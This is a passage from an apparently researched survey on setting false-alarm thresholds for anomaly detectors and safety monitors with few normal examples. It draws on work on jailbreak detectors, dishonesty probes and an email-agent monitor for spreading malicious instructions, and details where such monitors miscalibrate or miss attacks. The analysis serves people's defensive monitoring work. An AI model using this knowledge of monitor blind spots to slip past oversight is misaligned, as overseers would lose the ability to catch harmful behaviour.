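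Their own method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as 16,384 features, only about 100 of which are active for a typical input. The simpler of its two versions sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps the 25 to 400 features that are active most often. It scores each item by its distance from the nearest cluster's center, using only those features.

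This works because normal behavior is simpler within a cluster than overall. In the five models for which the researchers report it, the median number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation within a cluster ranges from 17.5 to 40.5. Scott and Nowak's result for relevant features is consistent with this, since the difficulty depends on the number of dimensions that matter rather than the number measured.

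Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about the number of examples. It compares the learned detector with an ideal one that knows the true cluster centers and the best features, and uses the same threshold for both:

share of safe items on which they disagree ≤ η + L × (ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) × c)

In this formula, s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster, and π is the share of safe items in the smallest cluster. L measures how concentrated safe scores are near the threshold, and c depends mainly on the spread within clusters. η and ρ represent errors in the clustering. If the clustering is accurate, quadrupling the number of examples halves the remaining error, regardless of the number of features.

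The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The safe examples are independent, and the autoencoder was fixed beforehand or learned from other safe examples.
- Distances within a cluster have an upper limit.
- Few safe items score very close to the threshold.
- There is a gap γ between how often the least active kept feature and the most active discarded feature are active.

In the experiments, the autoencoder learned from the same pool as the detectors. The theorem also doesn't show that the clustering errors η and ρ shrink with more data.

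The last assumption can require many examples. To find the right features with 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 8 ln(80d)/γ² examples, where d is the number of features and γ is the gap. With 16,384 features, that is about 45,000 examples for a gap of five percentage points and about 1.1 million for a gap of one point, more than five times what the study had. Doubling the number of features raises the requirement by only 5%. This is a condition for the proof, and the method may work with fewer examples.

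The theorem applies only to safe items. More safe examples can't show whether unsafe items lie far from the cluster centers.

Chen and colleagues did not calibrate a threshold either. They read the detection rates at 5% false alarms from the same safe items they used for evaluation. They also chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, so a deployer without any might choose worse settings.

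Using one threshold for all clusters also gave very uneven false positive rates. On LLaMA3-8B, one such threshold flagged 5% of safe items overall, but it flagged none in 71 of 98 clusters and more than half in seven others.

The detector did much worse on harmless items from new sources. Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets from outside the pool, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe items, the simpler version of their detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model. With the new items counted as safe, its AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, which means an unsafe item usually scored as less unusual than a harmless one. Using a small labeled sample restored most of the lost performance.

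The 206,000 examples gave little protection because they came from only 12 sources. A guarantee about new sources has to be calibrated on sources rather than individual examples, so the sample size is 12. A Good–Turing estimate would not have revealed the problem either, because it covers only uses that the existing sources could still produce.

### When a few examples are enough to rank well

Several other studies found that detectors rank well after surprisingly few examples, or that more examples hardly help. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) tested 14 detectors on simulated factory data with two or ten features. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and adding healthy examples brought insignificant benefits in most cases. The healthy data formed only three clusters,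 so even the smallest training set covered each cluster with many examples. The study therefore can't show whether 20 or 100 examples would have been enough. It also found that detectors lost more performance on new data when the training set was small, so a threshold that looked right in a small validation set might not have worked on new data.

Isolation forests are a well-known case of learning from small samples. Each tree in the forest splits the data at random until the points are separated, and points that take few splits to separate count as unusual. By default, the algorithm builds each tree from a random sample of only 256 examples. But a forest usually has 100 trees, each with its own sample, so the forest as a whole can learn from many more examples. A use that makes up 0.1% of the full pool is missing from 77% of these samples but appears in the rest. If a company has only 256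 examples in total, every tree uses the same ones, so a use missing from them is missing from the whole forest.

Siddiqui and colleagues measured how quickly this kind of detector learns, using 16 to 32,768 examples from three public datasets with 9, 10 and 50 features. On all three, the AUROC leveled off by around 1,024 examples. The number of features made little difference, but more complex patterns needed slightly more data. However, the researchers had already built the trees from a separate part of the data and used these examples only to count how many fell in each branch, so a detector that also had to build its trees would need more.

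Performance sometimes fell as the number of examples grew. On a dataset of space-shuttle measurements, one way of combining the patterns ranked anomalies steadily worse. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what is rare and what the dataset labels as an anomaly. More data made the detector's estimates of rarity more accurate, but this didn't help it find the labeled anomalies.

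Ting, Washio and colleagues (2017), in *Defying the gravity of learning curve*, argue from theory and experiments that nearest-neighbor detectors can also get worse with more data. This can happen when a new normal example lies close to a group of harmful items. An added example can only bring an item's nearest neighbor closer, so all scores fall or stay the same. But the harmful items' scores can fall by more than those of most normal items, which makes the ranking worse.

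A company can build the rule from a small sample and use the rest of its data to set the threshold, which always benefits from more examples.

The most striking results come from visual inspection, where a detector can start from a single normal image. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes the method. DINOv2, an image model that has already learned from a large collection of other pictures, turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. Nobody retrains the model for the new task. The detector stores the patches of the normal images and compares each patch p of a new image with the most similar stored patch q:

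patch score = smallest value of 1 − cos(p, q) over all stored patches q

The cosine is 1 when two patches point in the same direction, so a familiar patch scores close to 0. A scratch or a missing part produces patches unlike any in the store.

*AnomalyDINO* (2024) tested this approach with one to 16 normal images per product. The AUROCs for four of the products, in percent, were:

| Product | 1 image | 2 images | 4 images | 8 images | 16 images |
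|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsules | 98.4 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Chewing gum | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Candles | 87.9 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Cashews | 86.1 | 89.4 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 96.0 |

For capsules and chewing gum, one image was nearly as good as 16. For cashews, the result depended heavily on which image the researchers used. The standard deviation of the AUROC across runs was 3.6 points with one image and 0.3 points with 16.

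The pretrained model had learned from other pictures which visual differences matter, so the normal images only had to show what this product looks like. A deployer could similarly use a language model's activations without retraining the model. But normal images of one product resemble each other far more than help-desk conversations do, and a conversation about a password doesn't show what a normal refund request looks like.

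Even if these detectors ranked every defective image above every good one, they would have too few normal images to set a usable alarm threshold. A single image provides no held-out score. Leaving out one image at a time gives eight scores from eight images, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/9, or 11%. With 16 images it is 5.9%, still too high for a 5% target. The inspector would need at least 19 normal images before the detector could raise any alarm at that target, although one image was enough to rank defective capsules above good ones 98% of the time.

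## Ways to manage with fewer examples

Certifying a 1% false alarm rate takes 299 examples, and the help-desk company has 20. To manage with fewer, it could make an assumption about how normal conversations score, or use other data, such as older conversations, other companies' traffic or a few labeled examples of harm. Some of these methods give a usable threshold from 20 examples, but the company then relies on a premise that those examples can't confirm.

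### Assuming a bell curve

If normal scores follow a bell curve, the company needs only their average and standard deviation to set any threshold. Its 20 scores have an average of 31.25 and a standard deviation of 14.16. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the average, so the threshold for a 1% target is:

31.25 + 2.326 × 14.16 = 64.2

A monitor that uses only ranks could never raise an alarm with 20 examples and a 1% target. This threshold catches two of the company's five harmful test conversations.

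Even if the bell curve is right, the company has only rough estimates of its average and standard deviation. If many companies each used this method with 20 examples, they would average about 175 false alarms a day instead of 100. A tolerance limit for bell curves allows for this by using a larger multiplier from statistical tables. For 20 examples, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the multiplier is 3.295 and the threshold is 77.9. Assuming a bell curve reduces the number of examples needed from 299 to 20.

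The danger is that high scores may be more common than a bell curve predicts. Suppose the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve instead, while the scores themselves keep the same average and standard deviation. Most conversations would still score between 15 and 50, but the upper tail would be heavier:

| Target false alarm rate | Bell-curve threshold | False alarms a day at the target | Rate with the heavier tail | False alarms a day with the heavier tail |
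|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 | 500 | 6.6% | 660 |
| 1% | 64 | 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 75 | 10 | 1.2% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 84 | 1 | 0.62% | 62 |

If the company assumes the wrong curve, it gets about a third more false alarms than planned at a target false-alarm rate of 5%, and 62 times as many as planned at 0.01%. The average and standard deviation mostly reflect ordinary conversations, so the stricter the target, the more the threshold depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

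The company's own scores are only weak evidence of which curve is right. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 1.5% of samples of 20 would have a highest score as far above the average as the 71 from the error log. That is a reason to doubt the bell curve, but it comes from one conversation. The other 19 scores look consistent with a bell curve, and fitting the curve to them alone lowers the 1% threshold from 64 to 55. If the company instead fits the curve to the logarithms of all 20 scores, the 71 is not unusual and the threshold is 79.

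### Fitting only the tail

Extreme value methods make a weaker assumption. They ignore the ordinary scores and fit a curve to the highest ones. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, trace the theory to the North Sea flood of 1953. After the flood, engineers in the Netherlands had to choose a dike height that the sea would almost never exceed, which could be higher than any level yet recorded.

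The method relies on a theorem about the amounts by which values exceed a high cutoff. For most common distributions, these excesses approach a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, as the cutoff rises. The deployer picks a cutoff t, fits the curve to the excesses above it, and extends the curve to the target false alarm rate α:

threshold = t + (σ/γ) × ((αn/N)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of calibration scores and N is the number above the cutoff (the tail points). The fit gives σ, the scale of the excesses, and γ, the shape of the tail. A positive γ means a heavy tail, and a negative γ means the scores have an upper limit. When γ is zero, the excesses follow an exponential distribution and the threshold is t + σ × ln(N/(αn)).

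Siffer and colleagues usually start with about 1,000 values and put the cutoff at the 98% quantile, which leaves about 20 tail points. They warn that the fit is likely to fail with too few tail points. A lower cutoff would supply more points, but the theorem describes them less well.

In one test, a monitor measured the share of connection requests in each 50-millisecond window of traffic to detect network attacks. Its threshold was based on 1,000 windows recorded the day before, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Conformal p-values can't be that small with only 1,000 examples. The monitor caught 86% of malicious traffic flows and flagged fewer than 4% of harmless ones. The 4% figure doesn't show whether the method met its target, which applied to windows rather than flows.

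They also ran simulations with bell-curve data and a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, starting from 300 to 5,000 values. The average error in the threshold was low and shrank as more data arrived. But even a small error matters this far out in the tail, because on a bell curve, a threshold that is 5% too low raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.17%.

The standard large-sample formulas for the fit give a rough idea of how many tail points a deployer needs. The table assumes an exponential tail and a cutoff at the 98% quantile. It shows how many examples put the realized false alarm rate between half and twice the target about two times in three:

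| Target false alarm rate | Tail points | Calibration examples with a fitted tail | Calibration examples with ranks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 25 | about 1,250 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 220 | about 11,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 |

Fitting the tail roughly halves the number of examples needed. With only 20 tail points and a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about one calibration in six would produce more than ten times the intended number of false alarms.

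Fitting the tail saves very few examples at a 1% target. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses this target and requires at least 30 tail points above the 98% quantile, which takes about 1,500 calibration scores. With fewer, the monitor falls back on the ordinary quantile. By the same formulas, the fit reduces the variance of the realized rate by only about a sixth compared with ranks alone. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which describes a monitor for contaminated data streams, notes that a fitted tail can in principle reach rates below 1/n, but its experiments cover only targets of 1% and 0.1%.

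The help-desk company can't use the method because the top 2% of its 20 scores is less than one score. Even with 1,000 conversations, hidden groups could be a problem, because Siffer and colleagues designed the method for data with a single peak. If 0.5% of customers write in a language that scores far above everyone else's, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five of their conversations. A smooth curve fitted to those five scores and the 15 ordinary scores in the top 2% may describe neither group.

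### Smoothing the scores

Kernel smoothing replaces each calibration score with a small bell curve centered on it. The p-value of a new conversation is then the share of the total area that lies above its score:

p = average over all calibration scores sᵢ of [1 − Φ((s − sᵢ)/h)]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and h is the bandwidth, the width of each small curve. Because the curves extend beyond the highest calibration score, the p-value can be arbitrarily small.

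But the size of a small smoothed p-value depends mainly on the bandwidth. The harmful conversation that scored 88 has a conformal p-value of 4.8%, the smallest possible with 20 examples. Its smoothed p-value is 0.08% with a bandwidth of 8 and 0.00005% with a bandwidth of 4. The data don't show how often normal conversations score above 71, so that part of the curve comes from the smoothing.

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, include this method in their software package but call it "strictly not conformal". It has no finite-sample guarantee for the false alarm rate. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, prove that smoothed p-values become valid as the number of examples grows without limit, if the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate. This proof does not establish that the p-values are valid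 with only 20 examples.

The same study shows why smoothing is tempting. The researchers tested it on nine public datasets, with a 10% target for the share of alarms that are false. These are the averages over 20 trials for the five smallest:

| Dataset | Calibration examples | Anomalies caught with ranks | Anomalies caught with smoothing | False share of alarms with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
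| WBC (breast tumors) | 106 | 0% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 112 | 0% | 30% | 8.1% |
| WDBC (breast tumors) | 178 | 28% | 39% | 8.6% |
| Breast Cancer (Wisconsin) | 222 | 0% | 35% | 4.6% |
| Vowels (speech) | 703 | 0% | 12% | 3.5% |

The zeros occur because the p-values could not get small enough. To limit the share of alarms that were false, the researchers used a procedure that requires smaller p-values when it raises fewer alarms. The WBC test set had 56 items, so raising only one alarm required a p-value of at most 0.18%, but with 106 examples the smallest possible p-value is 0.93%.

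Smoothing kept the average share of false alarms below 10% in all five cases, but two problems weaken this evidence. The results varied so much between trials that an average as high as 19.7% would have passed the study's check on WBC. The researchers also chose the best detector for each trial using labeled anomalies, which a deployer with only normal examples doesn't have.

### Reweighting old conversations

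A company with too few recent examples may have older ones from a time when customers asked about different things. It can give more weight to the old conversations that resemble current traffic. The weight of each kind of conversation is its share of current traffic divided by its share of the calibration set.

Suppose the company sells a bad batch of products, and half of all conversations are now about faults. Only three of its 20 calibration conversations (15%) were about faults. Each of those three gets a weight of 0.50/0.15, or 3.33, and each of the other 17 gets 0.50/0.85, or 0.59.

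The threshold now depends heavily on three conversations. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all weights are equal, this is the number of examples. Here it is 20²/39.2, or about 10, so the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from half as many equally weighted examples. Like the effective n for grouped messages, this number can't replace a count in the rule for certifying a threshold.

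The weights also change the conformal p-value. If a new conversation has score s and weight w, the formula becomes:

p = (total weight of calibration scores at least as high as s + w) / (total weight of all calibration scores + w)

For a conversation about a faulty product, the smallest possible p-value is 3.33/23.33, or 14.3%, so with a 5% target the monitor could never raise an alarm on half of the company's traffic.

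A randomized version of the formula removes this limit. When a conversation scores above the whole calibration set, the monitor draws its p-value at random between zero and the old minimum. The guarantee still holds, but whether the monitor raises an alarm now depends partly on chance. At a 5% target, a conversation about a faulty product would raise an alarm only 35% of the time, even with a score of 10,000. Hennhöfer and Preisach therefore describe a choice between a monitor that can't raise alarms, one that raises them inconsistently, and a smoothed one without a finite-sample guarantee.

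In their experiments on WDBC, the unweighted rank method caught 28% of anomalies. It caught none with weights alone, 9% with weights and random draws, and 35% with weights and smoothing. On a larger dataset of satellite measurements, with 2,199 calibration examples, weighting reduced the rank method's detection rate only from 25.9% to 24.9%.

The experiments measure the harm from reweighting but not its benefit, because the researchers split each dataset at random. Normal test items therefore came from the same source as the calibration examples, and there was no real change to correct. The researchers estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration items from test items. Anomalies appeared only in the test set, so the classifier may have given them high weights, which would have raised their smallest possible p-values and made them harder to catch.

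Reweighting also works only if conversations of a given kind still score as they did before and every kind in current traffic appears in the old examples. If current traffic includes Swahili but the old examples don't, the company has no Swahili conversations to give more weight.

### Borrowing from other deployments

A vendor that sells the same monitor to many companies may have millions of normal conversations from existing customers. A new customer would like to use a threshold based on those conversations. Thai and Nguyen studied this problem in factories, where an inspector has a few normal photographs of a new product and many photographs of other products.

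The researchers first tested the detector alone. It learns from one to eight normal images of a product and compares new images with them. With four images, leave-one-out calibration gives four scores, so the detector can't raise an alarm if the false-alarm target is below 20%. The researchers then altered the test images but kept the calibration images clean. On MVTec, a collection of 15 product types, the detector flagged 34.1% of normal images with added noise, 33.6% of those compressed as JPEG files, about 22% of those blurred and about 21% of those brightened.

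The 34.1% is an average, and the rate varied widely between products. Nine of the 15 exceeded the 20% target, and the median was 21.5%. With eight images per product, the rate for noisy images was still 28.1%. On VisA, a second collection with 12 product types, the rates with four images stayed between 13.3% and 14.6%. The alterations raised the scores of normal images in MVTec but barely changed them in VisA. An inspector with four clean images could not tell which case applied.

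Thai and Nguyen then divided the other products into three groups. They used the first two to convert scores into ranks and propose thresholds, and the third to certify one of those thresholds. If none passed, the procedure switched the alarm off.

For a guarantee about a new product, each existing product counts as one example, however many images it has. Certifying rates of 20%, 10% and 5% therefore requires at least 14, 29 and 59 products, respectively. The certification groups contained only three or four. Even with no false alarms, three products can support a 20% limit with at most 48.8% confidence, and four with at most 59.0%.

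The researchers ran 960 configurations, varying the datasets, the number of images, the target, the alterations and how they selected images from other products. None produced a usable threshold, and the lowest upper bound on the false alarm rate was 95%. Thai and Nguyen point out that the failures all have the same cause, so they are not independent. Moving more products into the certification group would not have helped either, because at most 13 were available.

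Counting images instead of products gave each certification group between 72 and 191 examples, and the procedure found a threshold in 37% to 60% of cases. But a certificate obtained this way covers new images from the same mixture of products, not images of a new product.

They also tried pooling all the images from other products without certifying anything. The table shows the average false alarm rates for normal images of the new product:

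| Images used for calibration | New product from | Rate at 5% target | Rate at 10% target | Rate at 20% target | Defects caught at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec | MVTec | 7.5% | 13.1% | 24.2% | 40% |
| VisA | VisA | 6.0% | 11.1% | 20.8% | 32% |
| MVTec | VisA | 2.8% | 4.8% | 9.9% | 17% |
| MVTec | MPDD (metal parts) | 3.0% | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19% |

Pooling makes it possible to set a 5% target, which can't be done with four images of the product alone. The average rates are close to that target, so a deployer could reasonably start with a pooled threshold. Within a collection, however, the average was always above the target, and an average doesn't show how badly the threshold fits the worst product.

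The same arithmetic applies to a monitor vendor. Suppose it has 12 customers and 50,000 normal conversations from each. The vendor can use these 600,000 conversations to set a very precise threshold for its existing mix of customers, but they count as only 12 examples for a 13th customer. Even if the threshold flagged none of the 600,000, the vendor could certify only that a new customer's conversations have at most a 22% chance of raising an alarm.

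With 59 customers and no false alarms, the vendor could certify a false alarm rate of at most 5%, but this limit applies to the average across new customers. It would hold even if one new customer in 20 had every conversation flagged. To limit the rate for individual customers, the vendor could find the threshold that flags 1% of each existing customer's conversations and use the highest of the 59. It could then be 95% confident that at most 5% of future customers would have a false alarm rate above 1%. However, the most unusual customer would set the threshold for everyone, so the monitor would miss more harm at all the others.

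Both guarantees hold only if the old and new customers resemble random draws from the same population. This condition would fail if the first 59 customers were all online shops and the next was a hospital.

### Adding a few labeled examples

A few examples of what the monitor should catch, such as harm, can improve a scoring rule considerably. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a language model's activations to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used about 8,000 synthetic examples for training and tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them from real use.

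They then trained the probe further on a few labeled conversations from the kind of data it would be used on. As few as 32 conversations, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, improved the average AUROC. With more examples, the probe did better than a 70-billion-parameter language model given written instructions for the same task. The synthetic examples helped even when the researchers had 256 real ones.

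Without the extra examples, the probe ranked conversations well, with an average AUROC of about 0.92, but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false alarm rate. The word "emergency" set it off when a user asked about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit. Its scores are meant to be probabilities but were too low on most datasets, so a deployer can't take them at face value when setting a threshold.

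The 32 labeled conversations can't be used to set a threshold either. The probe was trained on them, and only 16 are low-stakes, so the smallest possible p-value would be 5.9%.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) went further and trained probes with one to ten examples of the behavior they should detect. Some probes were trained to recognize spam, with 1,750 ordinary emails as normal examples, and others to recognize dishonest answers from a language model, with 340 honest answers. They compared this method with balanced training, which uses equally few examples of both kinds.

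The extra normal examples raised the average detection rate of the five best probes at 1% false alarms by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 points for dishonesty. The AUROC rose by about 0.05 in both tasks. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the gain in AUROC disappeared.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of examples this way raised detection by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell with 10 or 20 times as many examples, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails.

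The benefit of extra normal emails did not clearly carry over to spam text messages. With one to ten examples, detection at a 1% false alarm rate was 3.1 points lower than with balanced training. The researchers caution that spam is an easy concept for current language models, so the results may not hold for subtler misconduct.

They measured detection at a 1% false-alarm rate on a labeled test set, so they didn't have to choose a threshold in advance. A deployer does have to choose one, and needs normal examples that weren't used in training to set it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an earlier deception probe this way, training it on labeled statements but setting its threshold for 1% false alarms on 1,000 ordinary control samples. A company with 1,750 ordinary emails could likewise hold back 299 to certify a 1% rate and train on the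 other 1,451.

Even with only 20 normal conversations, a better scoring rule would help the help-desk company catch more harmful ones. The company has to set a cautious threshold at the highest normal score, which now misses four of its five harmful conversations. If it used a few labeled examples to find a rule that scored most harmful conversations above every normal one, a threshold set the same way would catch most of them. The company could still certify only that its false alarm rate is at most 14%.

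## When calibration traffic differs from later traffic

The 14% limit covers only conversations like those of the invited customers in the trial week. Once the public uses the help desk, the false alarm rate can miss the target for two separate reasons:

later rate − target = (rate in the calibration source − target) + (later rate − rate in the calibration source)

The first difference, sampling error, arises because the company has only a sample of trial-week conversations. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of conversations sampled. The second difference, mismatch, depends on how often later conversations score above the threshold compared with trial-week ones, so collecting more trial-week conversations doesn't reduce it.

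Chen and colleagues prove a bound that covers sampling error alone. If a deployer sets a threshold that at most a share q of its m safe calibration examples exceed, then with probability at least 1 − δ the realized false alarm rate is at most:

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

At 95% confidence, the second term falls from 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 examples to 0.43 with 100,000. But the proof assumes that calibration examples and later items come from the same source.

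Even a modest shift in scores can matter. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and later conversations score slightly higher on average with the same spread. The table shows the later false alarm rate when the company has unlimited trial-week data and so no sampling error at all:

| Target false alarm rate | Later scores 0.25 standard deviations higher | 0.5 higher | 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2% | 12.6% | 26% |
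| 1% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.48% | 1.8% |

For the help desk, a quarter of a standard deviation is only 3.5 points on the anomaly score. The same shift multiplies false alarms more when the target false-alarm rate is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies them by about five at a 5% target and by 18 at a 0.1% target.

When later traffic differs from calibration traffic, a certified threshold can become less reliable as the sample grows. If companies use the highest of 59 scores to certify a 5% rate, their average rate is only 1.7%, which leaves room for some mismatch. When later scores are a quarter of a standard deviation higher, about 18% of companies exceed 5%, although the method is supposed to keep that share to at most 5%. With 1,000 examples, the certified threshold is the 39th-highest score and the average rate is 3.9%, which leaves less room. The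 same shift then puts about 96% of companies above 5%.

### A false alarm rate that stayed at 8.7%

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) measured the effect across a very wide range of sample sizes, using simulated proton collisions. Physicists search for a new particle by looking for a surplus of unusual collisions within a narrow range of masses. To learn how ordinary collisions score, they use collisions on either side of that range, where they expect almost no new particles. These collisions are the calibration set, and those inside the range are the later traffic.

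With a 5% target, the detector flagged 8.7% of ordinary collisions inside the range. The researchers repeated the calibration with sets of 100 to 380,000 collisions, and the average rate stayed at about 8.7%. When they calibrated on ordinary collisions from inside the range instead, the rate was 4.5%. A real search can't calibrate this way, because nobody knows in advance which collisions inside the range are ordinary.

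The cause was a small difference in scores. Mass was not one of the detector's inputs, but some of its inputs vary with mass, so ordinary collisions scored slightly higher inside the range, averaging 0.292 compared with 0.283 outside. Araz and Spannowsky deliberately chose a detector that was sensitive to this difference, and they expect other detectors to show a smaller gap. Reweighting the calibration collisions brought the rate back to 5.0%, but it required a large sample from inside the range.

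Over many items, such a gap can look like a discovery. At a 5% rate, the search would have flagged about 3,100 of its roughly 62,000 collisions. It flagged more than that, by 46 standard deviations, and physicists usually require five to announce a new particle. Almost all of the extra flagged collisions were ordinary. Similarly, a company that tracks its daily number of alarms could mistake a change in its customers for an attack.

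### From curated prompts to real users

Monitors for language models show larger gaps. Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. They set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. For MTK, their main detector, the rate on other Dolly prompts was close to 5%. They then applied the thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users. The table shows the false alarm rates for detectors built on four language models:

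| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK (compares a prompt with stored harmless and malicious ones) | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe (simple classifier on activations) | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe (compares the model's gradients) | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect (looks for signs of refusal in activations) | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
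| Windowed perplexity (measures how improbable the text is) | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Some of this could be chance, since 200 prompts give only a rough threshold. But Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the two kinds of prompt were exchangeable, the measured rate would exceed about 9% only one time in 20, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table exceed that. The researchers also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly set. This gave a lower false alarm rate on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did, so the difference must come from the kind of prompt, not the number of examples.

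The gap has a second cause for MTK and the linear probe. Both detectors had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so they gave prompts in that style especially low scores, which made the threshold too low for other prompts. A deployer could make the same mistake by using one collection both to build a scoring rule and to set its threshold, even if no prompt is used twice. This can't fully explain the gap, because windowed perplexity didn't use Dolly prompts to build its scoring rule and still exceeded the target on all four models.

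The Dolly thresholds also failed on WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, where 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the target. Removing prompts that contained obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

With thresholds set using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false alarm rate on new ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama-2, its average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The old threshold caught more attacks partly because it flagged many prompts of every kind.

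### From one group of real users to another

Calibration prompts can differ from later traffic even when they come from real users. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. On prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of chatbot conversations, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

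With 10,000 calibration prompts, the standard deviation in the false alarm rate from sampling is only 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the difference comes from the mismatch between the two collections. Karne had applied the same filters to both, but English made up 46% of the WildChat prompts and 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal details. At 10,000 conversations a day, a company that used the WildChat thresholds on LMSYS-like traffic would have 200 to 360 false alarms a day instead of 100. If it used the LMSYS thresholds on WildChat-like traffic, it would have 20 to 50, and probably wouldn't notice that the monitor had become less sensitive.

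A change of template can have the same effect within a single application. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) studies DonkeyRail, a monitor for email agents that pass messages to one another. DonkeyRail gives a high score to a reply that closely resembles the records the agent looked up, because a malicious instruction may spread by getting agents to copy it. But some copying is legitimate, such as when a user asks for a quotation.

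Xiao calibrated the monitor on 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The rule allowed at most three alerts among the 192, and the resulting threshold produced none for either model. On another 192 legitimate replies from each model, with new request templates and record formats, the threshold produced 15 alerts for Luna (7.8%) and 69 for Sol (35.9%). Because the templates and formats changed together, Xiao doesn't attribute the failure to either one. An earlier test in which calibration and test replies shared templates produced no false alerts.

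The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 templates. If we treat the templates as random draws, the absence of alerts across all 24 shows only that the alert rate is at most 12%. Luna's 7.8% is within that limit, so an unlucky choice of templates could explain it, but Sol's 35.9% is far above the limit. A company that treated the 192 replies as independent would have expected a rate of at most 1.5% from both models.

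When a threshold is set on one source and used on others, the average false alarm rate can be close to the target even if some rates are far above it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of rule violations in 20 areas of regulation, including data protection, health privacy and finance. Unlike a one-class detector, it learns from labeled pairs of compliant and violating cases. They set its threshold for 5% false alarms in one area and applied it in each of the others, for 380 combinations in all. The median false alarm rate was 7%, but the 95th percentile was 26% to 31%, so about one combination in 20 had at least five times the intended rate.

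The average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within an area to 0.943 across areas. The detector still ranked violations above compliant cases, but all scores moved up or down between areas.

Part of the spread in false alarm rates is sampling error, since the test sets contained only 16 to 100 pairs. Even if every area had 100 compliant cases for calibration and 100 for testing, chance alone would put the 95th percentile of the false alarm rate at about 11%. Areas with fewer cases would vary more, so the study measures the mismatch in the worst areas only roughly. The same difficulty affects Gao's AgentDojo monitor, which had a 10% target but reached 18.7% on new cases, perhaps because the cases were not fully independent.

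If a monitor uses the activations of the company's chatbot, an update to the chatbot may also change the scores, even for identical conversations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) handles this by rescoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and setting a new threshold from the new scores.

### One overall rate for different groups

A monitor can meet its target while it flags nearly every conversation from some of the company's customers. The overall false alarm rate is an average over groups:

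overall rate = sum of (share of normal traffic × false alarm rate) over all groups

A group that makes up a share w of normal traffic can therefore have a false alarm rate as high as α/w without pushing the overall rate above α. If w is α or less, the group's rate can be 100%.

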